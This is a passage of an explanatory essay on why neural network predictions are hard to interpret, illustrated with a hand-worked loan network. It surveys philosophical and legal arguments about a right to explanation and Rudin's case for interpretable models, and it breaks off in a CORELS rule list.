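# Why neural network predictions are hard to read, and what transparent, accountable decisions would require

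## How a neural network predicts, and why people cannot follow it

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a loan application or a medical scan, into a prediction by passing numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that control this arithmetic. It repeatedly adjusts them until the program's predictions come close to the known answers for many past cases. Neural networks can recognise faces, read medical images and write text, and on images and text they usually beat the simpler methods that people can check by eye. But their predictions come without an explanation of why the input led to that result, and the engineers who trained them can seldom supply one.

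People call such a program a black box because they can see what goes in and what comes out, but not how the program turns one into the other. The research field that studies this problem is called explainable AI, or XAI. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) states the field's common demand that decisions in sensitive areas such as healthcare and finance be transparent, accountable and understandable to people. The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published the survey in 2021, before the launch of ChatGPT, and its scope is narrower than its title suggests. It deals mainly with tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns like a bank's customer records, and mentions only a few methods for deep learning, which uses networks with many layers. Its catalogue of methods is therefore a poor guide to today's large language models.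 Its definitions have held up better and are the natural place to start.

### From examples to a model

Supervised learning, as Burkart and Huber define it, starts from *n* solved examples. Each one pairs a list of numbers *x*, which describes a case, with a target *y*, the known answer. If the target is a label, such as "repaid" or "defaulted", the task is classification; if it is a quantity, the task is regression. The aim is a model, a function with *h(x) = y*, that also works for cases whose answer nobody knows yet. To compare candidate functions, the modeller picks an error measure *S*, for instance the squared deviation (*h(x)* − *y*)². Each example then gives one error, and a candidate function *h* has an average error *E(h)* over all *n* of them:

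$$E(h) = \frac{e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n}{n}, \qquad \text{where } e_i = S(h(x_i), y_i)$$

Training looks for the function with the lowest *E(h)* in $\mathcal{H}$, the set of functions that the modeller allows. $\mathcal{H}$ could contain all decision trees of depth three (a decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions), or all neural networks with one hidden layer. The choice of $\mathcal{H}$ matters because the formula includes only error, so training does not favour a function that a person could follow unless someone builds that preference into $\mathcal{H}$ beforehand.

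The functions in a family of neural networks share one layout and differ only in their weights, the numbers by which the network multiplies the values passing through it. Mathematicians can minimise the average error exactly for a linear regression but not for a neural network, so engineers use gradient descent. It starts with arbitrary weights and calculates, for each one, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the average error. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error and repeats the calculation with the new weights. The final weights are usually good but not the best possible.

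The learning algorithm is the procedure that searches for weights, and the model is the fixed function that results, which a bank or a hospital then applies to new cases. A person can understand the learning algorithm perfectly well and still have no idea what the model does.

### A loan network worked by hand

Take a network that decides on loans from two inputs, income *x₁* and debt *x₂*, both in some convenient unit. It first computes two intermediate numbers:

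*a* = max(0, *x₁* − *x₂*)

*b* = max(0, *x₁* + *x₂* − 1)

It then computes the score 2*a* − 3*b* and approves the loan if the score is 1.5 or more. Engineers call *a* and *b* hidden units. A unit is on when the expression inside its max(0, …) is positive, and it passes that value along. Otherwise it is off and contributes nothing.

Suppose three people with no debt apply for a loan. For an income of 0.5, *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0, so the score is 1 and the network refuses the loan. For an income of 1, *a* is 1 and *b* is still 0, so the score is 2 and the network approves it. For an income of 2, *a* is 2 and *b* is now 1, so the score is 4 − 3 = 1. The network refuses this third applicant, who earns twice as much as the one it approved.

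Each combination of switches gives its own formula, and there are four combinations:

| Units switched on | Score | Effect of one more unit of income | Effect of one more unit of debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *a* only | 2*x₁* − 2*x₂* | +2 | −2 |
| *b* only | 3 − 3*x₁* − 3*x₂* | −3 | −3 |
| both | 3 − *x₁* − 5*x₂* | −1 | −5 |

The effects hold as long as the applicant stays within the same combination. For a debt-free applicant, raising income from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the score, and raising it from 1 to 2 subtracts 1.

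No single weight in the loan network shows whether it favours high incomes. Income enters both *a* and *b* with a weight of +1, but in the score *a* counts for +2 and *b* for −3. The effect of income therefore depends on which units are on, which in turn depends on the applicant's income and debt together. In a linear model, where the score is a weight times income plus a weight times debt, the weight on income would be enough to tell.

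Anyone can work through the two-unit network with a pencil, but the task quickly becomes harder as units are added and combined. A layer of 20 such units can cut the plane of two inputs into at most 211 regions, each with its own formula. With 20 inputs, the same layer can produce up to 2²⁰ regions, a little over a million. Large networks have millions or billions of weights and stack their layers, so whether a unit deep inside is on depends on the units in earlier layers. To say what a weight does for one applicant, somebody would have to trace which units the applicant's data turns on and off, and the finding could be wrong for the next applicant.

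### Weights in full view

The layout, six weights, constant −1 and cut-off given here describe the loan network completely. The owner of a large network could likewise publish a complete description, with every weight in a file. Anyone with a computer could then reproduce any prediction exactly, but they would still not know why the network makes it.

This is partly because a single weight has no meaning on its own. If we multiply both weights inside *a* by ten and divide the weight of *a* in the score by ten, *a* becomes max(0, 10*x₁* − 10*x₂*) and the score becomes 0.2*a* − 3*b*. Every applicant still gets the same score, but a reader of the file might conclude that the importance of income and debt had changed. The order of the units is also arbitrary, and ten units can be arranged in more than 3.6 million ways without changing the predictions, so two files can look completely different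 and still describe the same model.

In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) summarise the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between three kinds of knowledge about a program: how the algorithm works as a whole, how programmers implemented it in code, and how a particular run went, including the hardware and data. Publishing the code and weights lets people see the code and repeat the run, but it does not explain how the algorithm works as a whole, which is what people who ask for transparency generally want. In *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, Longo and Kudina (2026) similarly criticise the black-box metaphor for suggesting that opening the box would reveal a secret inside. They point out that disclosing code does not make it intelligible to the public.

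### Secrecy, skill and scale

Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms*, looked at systems that sort and rank people and things (credit scoring, fraud detection, search engines, spam filters) and found that "opaque" could mean three different things. A company or a state may keep the system secret on purpose. The people concerned may lack the training to read code (technical illiteracy). Or the opacity may come from how machine learning algorithms work and the scale at which they operate.

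The right remedy depends on which of these sources of opacity is at work. A court order can end secrecy, and a hired expert can read the code for an applicant who cannot. Neither solves the problem of scale, because even an expert with the full file cannot follow the system. These sources do not always occur together. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a person will reoffend, is proprietary, so outsiders cannot inspect it. Yet Doboszewski and Elder relay an observation by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that its documentation suggests nothing too complicated to follow. Publishing COMPAS might therefore go a long way toward making it understandable, whereas publishing a large neural network would be only a first step, and possibly a disappointing one.

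In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) distinguish systems that are opaque in practice from systems that are opaque in principle. A competent person may lack the time to understand a system that is opaque in practice, because it has too many weights and connections to go through and because developers may replace it within weeks or months, before any review is complete. They hold that there may be no human in a position to understand a system that is opaque in principle. They think virtually every model trained on a large dataset is opaque in both ways, partly because training determines much of the program without human oversight.

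The claim about practice is hard to dispute, but the claim about principle seems too strong. People easily read many small models whose weights were set by training, so the lack of a human author cannot by itself make a model unreadable. Every step of a trained network's calculation can also be inspected once its weights are fixed. But there may be no description of those steps that is short enough to grasp and uses concepts people have. Whether such descriptions exist for large networks is an open empirical question, which researchers are now trying to answer by interpreting the networks' internal parts.

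### How a network learns, and what it learns

Another philosopher, Florian Boge, draws a different distinction, which Doboszewski and Elder also review, between not knowing how a network learns and not knowing what it has learned. The loan network can illustrate both kinds of ignorance.

Suppose the lender's records give the third applicant, whose income is 2, a target score of 2. The network's score was 1. We keep the inner weights fixed and take one step of gradient descent on the two outer weights, with squared error and a step size of 0.1. The slope of the error is 2 × (1 − 2) × 2 = −4 for the weight on *a*, and 2 × (1 − 2) × 1 = −2 for the weight on *b*. The step moves the first weight from 2 to 2.4 and the second from −3 to −2.8, so the applicant's score becomes 2.4 × 2 − 2.8 × 1 = 2, which matches the target. But the same step raises the score of the applicant with an income of 1 from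 2 to 2.4, and that of the applicant with an income of 0.5 from 1 to 1.2, although neither was involved in the correction. Further steps for other applicants would change these scores again. After thousands of steps, each weight's value depends on a great many cases, and nobody can give a specific reason for it.

Some algebra on the original weights gives the *what*. The network approves exactly those applicants whose income is at least 0.75 plus their debt and at most 1.5 minus five times their debt, so nobody with a debt above 0.125 gets a loan, at any income. A credit officer would surely want to know that, yet neither 0.75 nor 0.125 appears among the weights, and a person could watch every step of the training without noticing either. Conversely, the algebra requires no knowledge of how the weights came about. The *what* is mostly what matters to people who have to defend or contest decisions,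 but this algebra is infeasible for a network with a million weights.

### Could a person step through it?

The best-known attempt to define what it means to "follow" a model is Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), which noted that researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. In Lipton's strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can understand all of it at once. His test is whether a person could take the input and the weights and work through every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time. He calls this simulatability.

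A person can work through the loan network in under a minute, so it passes. At one multiplication per second, without sleep, the same person would need about eleven and a half days for a network that uses a million weights once each, and nearly 32 years for one that uses a billion, which nobody would call a reasonable time. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human limits narrow the ambiguity to a few orders of magnitude.

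Other models can fail this test too. A decision tree with thousands of branches fails if people must take in the whole tree, though the path a single case takes through it may be short. A linear model with enough inputs also fails. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a compact neural network could be more transparent than an unwieldy version of any of these. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to government in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*. They call a system glass-box if experts can inspect the logic it learned. Their example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores families in a Pennsylvania county for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses a logistic regression (a linear model adapted to give probabilities), so auditors can look up which variables push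 a score higher. But a regression with thousands of variables can be too complex for people to hold in mind, they add, and so can thousands of intersecting rules, even when humans wrote every one. They place the border between glass box and black box somewhere on a spectrum of complexity.

Researchers still sort models this way. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares models that people are supposed to be able to read, classes its decision trees as simulatable because the researchers capped their depth, not simply because they are decision trees.

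A model can pass this test, however, without its reader understanding the prediction. Someone who simulates the loan network for the applicant with an income of 2 gets a score of 1, which the computer had already provided. She has checked the arithmetic, but whether she understands why a higher income hurt depends on how she interprets *b*. Lipton's separate notion of decomposability requires every input, weight and calculation to have its own intuitive meaning. This standard is demanding and hard to pin down even for linear models. In his example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. A reader who takes a positive weight at face value may conclude that vaccines cause flu.

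His last kind of transparency, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model leads to a unique solution. When he wrote, they had no such guarantee for deep networks, and nobody fully understood why gradient descent worked well on them. He also says that humans have none of these kinds of transparency. We cannot trace the steps in a loan officer's brain either, but we still ask her to explain her decisions.

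### Black boxes, readable models and their readers

Burkart and Huber divide models into black boxes and interpretable models, which come from families restricted enough for people to understand, such as small trees, short rule lists or linear models. Their example is a tree that sorts iris flowers into species. If the petals are narrower than 0.8 centimetres, the flower is a *setosa*; if not, the next test is petal length. The spectrum that Rystrøm and colleagues describe is a fair objection to this division, but the division remains useful as long as each tree or rule list is checked for interpretability rather than assumed to have it.

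Two further pairs of terms describe when interpretability is introduced and how much an explanation covers. Interpretability is built in, or ante-hoc, if the modeller restricts the model family before training. It is post-hoc if the modeller trains a black box first and somebody then produces explanations for it, for instance by fitting a simple model that imitates its predictions. An explanation is global if it covers the entire model and local if it covers one prediction and its close surroundings.

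The loan network shows the difference between global and local explanations. The rule with its two limits on income is a global explanation, which every applicant can use. "More income would have raised your score" is a local one. It is true for the applicant with an income of 0.5 and false for the applicant with an income of 2, and neither can tell from the sentence which incomes it applies to. If the first applicant assumed it held at every income and came back with an income of 2, she would get the same score of 1 as before.

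There is a condition tucked into the survey's account of interpretable models: the model's *target group* has to understand them in their entirety. Opacity, then, is relative to a reader. Wood and Rebera say much the same when they tie it to users as well as systems. Scale may defeat everybody equally, but short of that limit it makes a large difference who is looking, and Burkart and Huber distinguish four audiences:

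- The non-expert receives the decision and knows neither the technology nor the field. He wants to know why the bank turned him down.
- The domain expert, say a credit officer or a doctor, knows the field but not machine learning. She wants to see which factors the model uses, compare them with what she knows, and decide whether to trust it.
- The system developer builds the system around the model and cares about how it functions overall, usually without knowing much about lending or medicine.
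- The AI developer trains the model and wants to find its faults and improve its accuracy.

If all four people were given the formulas for *a* and *b*, the AI developer would have what he needs, and the system developer probably would too. The credit officer would prefer the rule about income and debt, and might object that no sensible lender turns people away for earning too much. The rejected applicant would want to know about his own case and what he could do about it. An explanation that someone has to absorb in moments must also look different from one that she can study for days. Explanations can also be too simple, and a doctor may take offence at one pitched below her level.

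People can also learn a good deal about a system without seeing its algorithm. Longo and Kudina mention gig workers who have found tactics for gaming the surge pricing of ride-hailing apps. But those drivers use the apps many times a day and can try things out, while the loan applicant with an income of 2 applies only once. From a single refusal, he could hardly guess that the same network would have approved him at half the income.

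## The case that people are owed reasons for decisions about them

The applicant with an income of 2 wants to know why the bank turned him down. His wanting an explanation does not by itself oblige the bank to give one. Anyone who thinks the bank owes him an explanation has to say what he loses without it, and why that loss outweighs the trouble of providing it.

### Eight reasons for explaining a model

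Burkart and Huber list eight reasons for making models explainable. The last column of the table adds a distinction they don't make, between reasons that serve the people who build and use a model and reasons that the person judged could invoke against those people.

| Reason | What an explanation contributes | Who mainly needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Users learn the model's strengths and weaknesses before relying on it | The organisation that wants to use the model |
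| Causality | Users see how inputs relate to outputs, which gives them a sense of cause | Domain experts |
| Transferability | Users can judge where the model will work on new cases | The organisation using it |
| Informativeness | Users can check that the model serves its real purpose, and not only the one it was trained for | The organisation using it |
| Fair and ethical decisions | People can compare a decision with ethical standards | The person judged |
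| Accountability | Somebody can explain and justify the decision | The person judged, and the public |
| Making adjustments | Experts can compare the model with their own knowledge, and developers can find faults | Developers and domain experts |
| Proxy for other criteria | People can examine qualities that are hard to measure, such as safety, privacy or non-discrimination | Auditors and developers |

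A bank that neglects transferability mostly hurts itself, because its model may fail on new customers. Applicants also benefit from a better model, but that doesn't entitle them to see how it works. Trust is a weak basis for such a claim too, because the survey treats it as a condition for getting a model into use, and a bank could win an applicant's trust with a soothing account of a bad decision. That leaves fairness and accountability as the grounds on which an applicant could most plausibly demand reasons. Some person or organisation has to answer for an algorithm's actions, because an algorithm cannot reopen a file or pay compensation. The survey is therefore not quite right to describe the aim of accountability as making the algorithm itself accountable.

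Burkart and Huber think some systems need no explanation. Aircraft collision avoidance systems have worked for years without explanations, because engineers can state exactly what they should do and check that they do it. Explanations become necessary when something important cannot be written into the model's objective, such as fairness in a program that estimates whether people will reoffend. The loan network has the same problem, because its training minimises average error, which does not measure whether a refusal is fair.

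### Knowing the rules in order to use them

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes the moral argument in *The Right to Explanation*. Her argument applies to any opaque institution, whether or not it uses computers, and her opening example is Kafka's *The Trial*, whose hero never learns what he is charged with. Her first real-world example is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to evaluate schoolteachers and help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why.

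Vredenburgh understands a right as a limit on decision-makers' discretion. To establish a right, she has to show that it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, that it does so better than the alternatives, and that nobody could reasonably reject the burdens it imposes.

She has in mind people's interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to look after their own interests within an institution. People exercise it when they try to influence the rules, plan their lives to meet them, or get mistakes corrected. These abilities depend on one another. For example, spending three years paying off debts to qualify for a mortgage makes little sense if the bank might misapply its own rule and nobody could make it review the decision.

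Vredenburgh limits the right to an explanation to hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, because the institutions can coerce them or because they provide things people need, such as credit or work. A friend who declines to lend you money does not owe you an explanation. The people at the top of these institutions often know little about the lives of those they make rules for. She argues that people who cannot leave must at least be able to adapt to the rules and challenge errors. We already accept this about punishment, which is legitimate only if people had a chance to obey the law.

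One objection is that people need evidence of wrongdoing rather than explanations, and Kyle Behm's case partly supports it. In 2012 and 2013 Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs he was qualified for. All the applications involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father complained to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that the tests were discriminatory. Behm never got an explanation, but this little evidence was enough to start a complaint. His father, however, was a retired lawyer. Vredenburgh points out that most people in Behm's position would not have known what the score meant or why an employer should not use it. They need the reasons for using the test before they can see what is wrong with it.

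She therefore asks for two kinds of explanation, both based on the institution's rules. A normative explanation gives the rule and the main reasons for having or applying it. A causal explanation tells people what they would generally have to do to get the result they want, not how the computer reached a particular decision. For a loan, it would combine the bank's rule with general knowledge about what makes borrowers repay. The applicant needs both, because someone who knows only that higher earners tend to repay could raise their income past the loan network's upper limit.

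Vredenburgh recognises that a simple explanation may be too crude to help anyone, while one tailored to each person may cost the institution too much. She proposes a high-level description of the rules, with free experts to help people use it. She points to an Australian program that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's annual income evenly over the year. If a seasonal worker earned 26,000 dollars in six months and nothing in the other six, the program would credit her with 1,000 dollars every fortnight. It might then send her a debt notice for benefits she was entitled to in the fortnights when she earned nothing. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing how the program had processed their own file.

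The example works well partly because someone had written the faulty rule down as a line of arithmetic. With a neural network, someone must first extract a rule. Vredenburgh relies on techniques that fit a simpler model to imitate the network, and she regards them as cheap. If the imitation is poor, people will plan around a rule that the bank does not apply.

She argues that whoever runs the institution, public or private, has the duty to explain. People need to know the rule before they apply, so that they can prepare, and the reasons after a refusal, so that they can decide whether to contest it. She accepts a weaker duty where any single decision matters less. For example, a firm that turns down one job applicant might have to justify its hiring method only once statistics suggest it is unfair.

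### Fair procedure

A man convicted by a secret court has grounds for complaint even if he committed the crime. The argument from procedural justice rests on this intuition. It holds that giving people reasons is part of treating them properly, whether or not the decision was correct. Rystrøm and colleagues note that administrative law in most democracies requires officials to have reasons for consequential decisions and to communicate them to the people affected. One purpose of this requirement is to let those people contest the decision, so the procedural argument overlaps with Vredenburgh's.

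The case for giving reasons also covers people who never apply for anything. MINT's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy* summarises the philosopher Seth Lazar's argument that the public must be able to know and challenge how those who govern use their power, and that opaque computer systems may make this impossible. Explaining each refusal to the applicant would not meet that requirement, because no single applicant can see how the system treats everyone else.

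The public may also need reasons before a rule takes effect. When American agencies propose a rule, they publish the need for it, their authority to make it and their reasons, and then invite comments. Vredenburgh imagines the Federal Communications Commission asking citizens in 2017 only whether internet providers should have to treat all data equally. Most people would not have known what to consider, so their answers would have given them little influence. If an agency used a neural network to allocate benefits, the equivalent would be to explain and defend its criteria before deciding the first claim.

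The procedural argument is strongest against the state. A private bank does not govern its customers as a state governs its citizens, and they have no general claim to an equal say in its lending policy. Vredenburgh can still argue that the bank owes people an explanation, because they cannot easily do without credit.

### Who answers for a machine that learns?

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. For ordinary machines, responsibility depends on the operating manual, which specifies what the machine will do. The operator is responsible for the consequences if the machine works as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not.

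A machine that learns during use upsets this arrangement. Matthias describes an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will fall, but could not have predicted this particular failure, because the elevator had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. In another example, a network diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. Its programmers have made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms, which no pathologist is there to catch. Matthias argues that blaming the maker or the operator in such cases would be unjust, so nobody can fairly be held responsible for the harm. He thinks it is unrealistic to give up such machines, because simpler programs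 cannot do their work.

The natural reply is that someone chose to use the machine. A bank that installs a network it cannot read does so knowing that it won't be able to foresee some of the decisions. The bank also decides how thoroughly to test the network, which applicants to use it for and whether staff may overrule it. Matthias concedes part of this in a footnote, where he writes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without adequate warnings, though there may have been no safe alternative to sell.

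That qualification matters because a bank that decides on income and debt can plainly use something simpler than a neural network, though there may be no simple program that can run sixteen elevators in a ninety-storey tower well. A bank can also freeze the weights of its network and test it before use, whereas Matthias's elevator keeps changing. The gap he describes is therefore narrower for lending than for elevators.

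Blaming someone is also different from demanding an answer. Matthias notes that being responsible can mean being a fit target of resentment or praise, or being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs when asked. A bank might escape blame for an unforeseeable error and still have to correct it and explain why it relied on the network. The bank should then be ready to defend that choice before it starts using the system, and should owe the person harmed an answer as soon as something goes wrong.

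But the reply is incomplete. The manager who approved the network can tell the applicant why the bank bought it and how often it is right, but may not know why it refused him. The British data protection regulator's guidance, ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, distinguishes a "responsibility explanation", which tells people who developed and runs the system and whom to contact for a human review, from a "rationale explanation", which gives the reasons for the decision in plain language. Any bank can give a responsibility explanation, even if its model is opaque.

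### A true cause and an acceptable reason

We know the loan network's rationale from the algebra in the previous section. The bank could write to the applicant, "We refused you because your income is 2, and the limit for someone without debt is 1.5." This correctly tells him what caused the refusal, and it is useful because he learns which incomes the network would have approved. But it gives him no acceptable reason, because it doesn't explain why a high income should count against a borrower.

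The same letter could be reasonable from a charity that reserves cheap loans for people on modest incomes. The charity could defend its income limit, whereas the bank's limit is a by-product of weights that nobody chose for that purpose. Explaining what caused a decision is therefore different from justifying it, and the bank can explain its decision without being able to justify it.

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that credit applicants need justification, and that technical explanations often give them nothing they can use. A model might give income half the weight across all applicants, but if one applicant was refused because of her credit history, the general weights would mislead her. Górski compares the bank to a court, which we expect to connect the facts of the case with the law. Under Polish law, a judge who relies on an expert witness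 cannot justify the judgment merely by saying that the expert decided. Similarly, a bank should not be able to justify a refusal merely by pointing to a credit score. It should set out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and the reasoning that connects them to the refusal. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, also hold that people who contest a decision need to see its rationale as well as how the system works.

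The evidence that technical explanations confuse people is less direct than the legal argument, because the user studies that Górski describes most fully involved lawyers. The lawyers struggled with highlighted passages and with explanations unlike those in their normal work. Credit applicants might react differently to a short statement about their income and debts.

Separating the justification from the cause carries a greater danger. A judge's written reasons have force because a higher court can overturn the judgment if they are bad. If a bank writes its reasons after the score has arrived, they may be unrelated to the score. The bank could tell our applicant that it avoids people with unstable finances, a reasonable policy that played no part in his refusal. He might spend months collecting proof of stability and get the same score again. Górski suggests that large language models could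 draft justifications, but concedes that they sometimes present falsehoods as fact, so he wants to constrain them with logical rules that record how the scoring system works. Some constraint of this kind seems indispensable, because the applicant needs to know both what counted against him and why it should.

### Information without power

The scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford have pressed the well-known objection that disclosure can inform people without giving them any power to act. Canada's immigration department, for example, uses an algorithm to sort visitor visa applications by risk, and has published an impact assessment of the system and an outside review. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared these documents with discussions among applicants on Reddit. The applicants were still trying to work out the decision logic from one another's experiences, and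 the documents had not given them an understanding they could use.

People who write on Reddit may be more confused or more aggrieved than other applicants, and the comparison cannot show how they would have fared without the documents. But it does show that publication alone is not enough. The impact assessment is mostly set questions with yes-or-no or graded answers, which add up to a score for the system's overall impact. Officials can use that score to decide which safeguards the system needs, but it doesn't help an applicant work out what was wrong with her application.

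Vredenburgh would agree that an explanation is useless without a way to appeal, and she adds that a right to appeal is of little use to people who cannot tell whether they have grounds. The free experts she proposes are meant to help people work this out. When Indiana automated its welfare system, claimants received notices accusing them of "failure to cooperate". Before then, they could have phoned a caseworker to find out which signature or document was missing. Such a caseworker can help people correct their claims, but only if the agency pays for her and lets her get decisions changed.

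### Gaming, trade secrets and private data

Institutions often object that people who know the rules will game them. Cofone and Strandburg respond in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) by counting as gaming only strategic behaviour that is bad for society and gets people results they do not deserve. Borrowing money for a day to inflate a bank balance is gaming, but someone who pays off a debt because the lender cares about debt has become a better borrower. They also exclude people who use what they know to avoid an unjustified refusal. If our applicant's income of 2 came from two equal salaries and the form let him declare just one, he could get the network's approval by doing so, and it would be odd to call this an abuse of the system. Vredenburgh adds that explanations can discourage gaming if they describe what leads to repayment instead of which indicators the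 lender measures.

Companies also invoke trade secrets to avoid disclosure. A competitor might copy a disclosed system without paying to develop it, and if that happened often, companies would invest less. Cofone and Strandburg accept that this risk is sometimes real, but they do not want to let the company judge whether it is. They see what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which someone acting for others can pursue his own interests because they cannot watch him closely. In their view, those who make important decisions about people act partly for the public, and may claim secrecy to hide bias or careless work.

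They propose first disclosing how often the system is wrong, in which direction, and for which groups, because this reveals neither the system's design nor a way to game it. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 5 per cent of reliable borrowers in one district and 20 per cent in another. The presumption would then favour further disclosure, and the bank would have to explain the pattern or show why it should not reveal more. Companies could also show regulators details that they withhold from competitors.

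The argument's weak point is its claim that a private company acts for the public. A bank might reply that it acts for its shareholders, and that the state should forbid the specific harms it wants to prevent. The proposed test is also harder to run in lending, because a bank sees which borrowers default but not which of the people it refused would have repaid. It can only estimate its wrongful refusals, and the estimate could rest on self-serving assumptions.

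Privacy also limits the reasons a bank can give. If the bank tells an applicant that he resembles a particular customer who defaulted, it reveals something about that customer. Stating the rule on income and debt usually avoids this, because the bank can apply the rule to the applicant's own figures without showing him anyone else's. Auditors who need the underlying records can examine them in confidence.

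### When nobody can supply the reasons

All of this assumes that someone can state the reasons for a decision. In *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) argues that the kind of explanation people have moral reasons to want is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to get from automated systems. She recommends judging the systems by their outcomes.

For Vredenburgh, the explanation people are owed depends on what is at stake. If an institution hands out benefits that people compete for, she would accept rather abstract explanations, as long as the competitors are equally well placed to use them. If the stakes are high and the institution imposes harms or distributes things people are entitled to, the right to explanation rules out any opaque procedure that gives people no chance to learn how to meet its rules. She treats credit as an entitlement, so if nobody could summarise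 a bank's network, the bank would have to stop using it to refuse loans, however accurate it was.

She does not want to ban complex models everywhere, because accurate predictions can make the distribution of benefits fairer. Some reliable borrowers might get a loan if the bank uses the network but be refused if it uses a simpler model. A ban would harm these borrowers, and the amount of harm would depend on how much accuracy the bank lost by switching.

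## The case for using only models that people can read

If a model that people can read predicts as well as a neural network, an institution loses nothing by using it instead. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that this is usually the case for tabular data whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of past arrests. Cynthia Rudin, who has built prediction models for hospitals, courts and New York's electricity grid, wants institutions to base decisions about bail, medical treatment or credit on interpretable models. She objects to the common practice of training a black box and then building a second model to explain it.

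### Why an exact explanation would replace the model

Rudin's main argument concerns surrogate models, which are simple models built to imitate a black box. A surrogate's fidelity is how often its output matches the black box's. If the fidelity were perfect, she argues, the surrogate could replace the black box. Otherwise, the surrogate is wrong about some cases. A surrogate with 90 per cent fidelity gives the wrong account of one decision in ten, and a person who receives an explanation cannot tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.

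The loan network illustrates both possibilities. The rule with two limits on income matches all its decisions, so a bank that has the rule can delete the network. But suppose an analyst finds only the lower limit and tells applicants that the network approves anyone whose income is at least 0.75 plus their debt. If ten applicants in a hundred meet this condition but exceed the upper limit, the analyst's rule has 90 per cent fidelity. The ten people it gets wrong, including the man with an income of 2, are the ones who most need an explanation.

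Even high fidelity would not be enough for Rudin, because a surrogate can produce the same outputs as the model from different inputs. She also wants explanations to be faithful, meaning that they report what the model used. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. In the data she has worked with, however, age and criminal history are both correlated with race. A surrogate could therefore imitate such a model fairly well with a rule that predicts arrest because a person is black, and this rule would badly mislead a judge about what the model uses.

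A defender of black-box models can answer that a statement may be incomplete without being false. "For applicants without debt, the upper limit is 1.5" leaves out applicants with debts, but it is true and helps the people it covers. It isn't meant to imitate the whole network, so Rudin's dilemma does not apply to it. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, accept that partial explanations have some use. For instance, an explanation sometimes makes it obvious that a network misclassified an object because it relied on the wrong part of the picture.

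Rudin says we should call these explanations summaries or trends, because the word "explanation" implies an account of what the model did. She adds that a summary can omit so much that it no longer makes sense. Her example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that mattered most for a classification. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. They show which part of the image the network used, but not how the network used it.

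This answer works well against vague summaries but less well against exact statements, such as the one about the upper limit. Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" is therefore too strong. But we know the upper limit only because the network has two units and we could solve it by algebra. With a large network, it is usually hard to say which people a partial statement holds for, and that practical difficulty is enough to make her worry serious.

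### Training with a restricted choice

To train an interpretable model, Burkart and Huber use the same minimisation as for any other model, but restrict the choice of functions:

$$E(w^*) = \min_{w \in \mathcal{I}} E(w)$$

*E* is the average error on the training examples, as before. $\mathcal{I}$ is the part of $\mathcal{H}$ that contains only interpretable models, and *w\** is the model in $\mathcal{I}$ with the lowest error. Because *w\** also belongs to $\mathcal{H}$, its training error can't be lower than that of the best model in $\mathcal{H}$. But it may do equally well on new cases, which are the ones that matter.

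Rudin also builds in a preference for short models. For a model *f* that makes yes-or-no predictions, she minimises

(share of training cases that *f* gets wrong) + *λ* × (size of *f*)

where the size might be the number of rules. If *λ* is 0.01, each extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point, so with 1,000 training cases it has to correct ten more of them than it spoils.

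Rudin expects this search to succeed often. A limited dataset usually allows many different models with almost the same error, and if there are enough of them, some are probably simple. She presents this as a theory of why accurate and readable models exist in so many fields, and it does not guarantee one for any particular problem. Finding the simple model can also be very hard. Gradient descent works by small adjustments, so it does not suit a list of rules, where each rule is either included or not. Checking every possible list might take a laptop until the end of the universe, even for a fairly small dataset.

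### A rule list

A program called CORELS avoids most of that work by using theorems to rule out large groups of lists at once. It took less than a minute to find the best list for a dataset from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

| Step | Condition | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the person is male and aged 18 to 20 | Arrest |
| 2 | Otherwise, if aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences | Arrest |
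| 3 | Otherwise, if there are more than three prior offences | Arrest |
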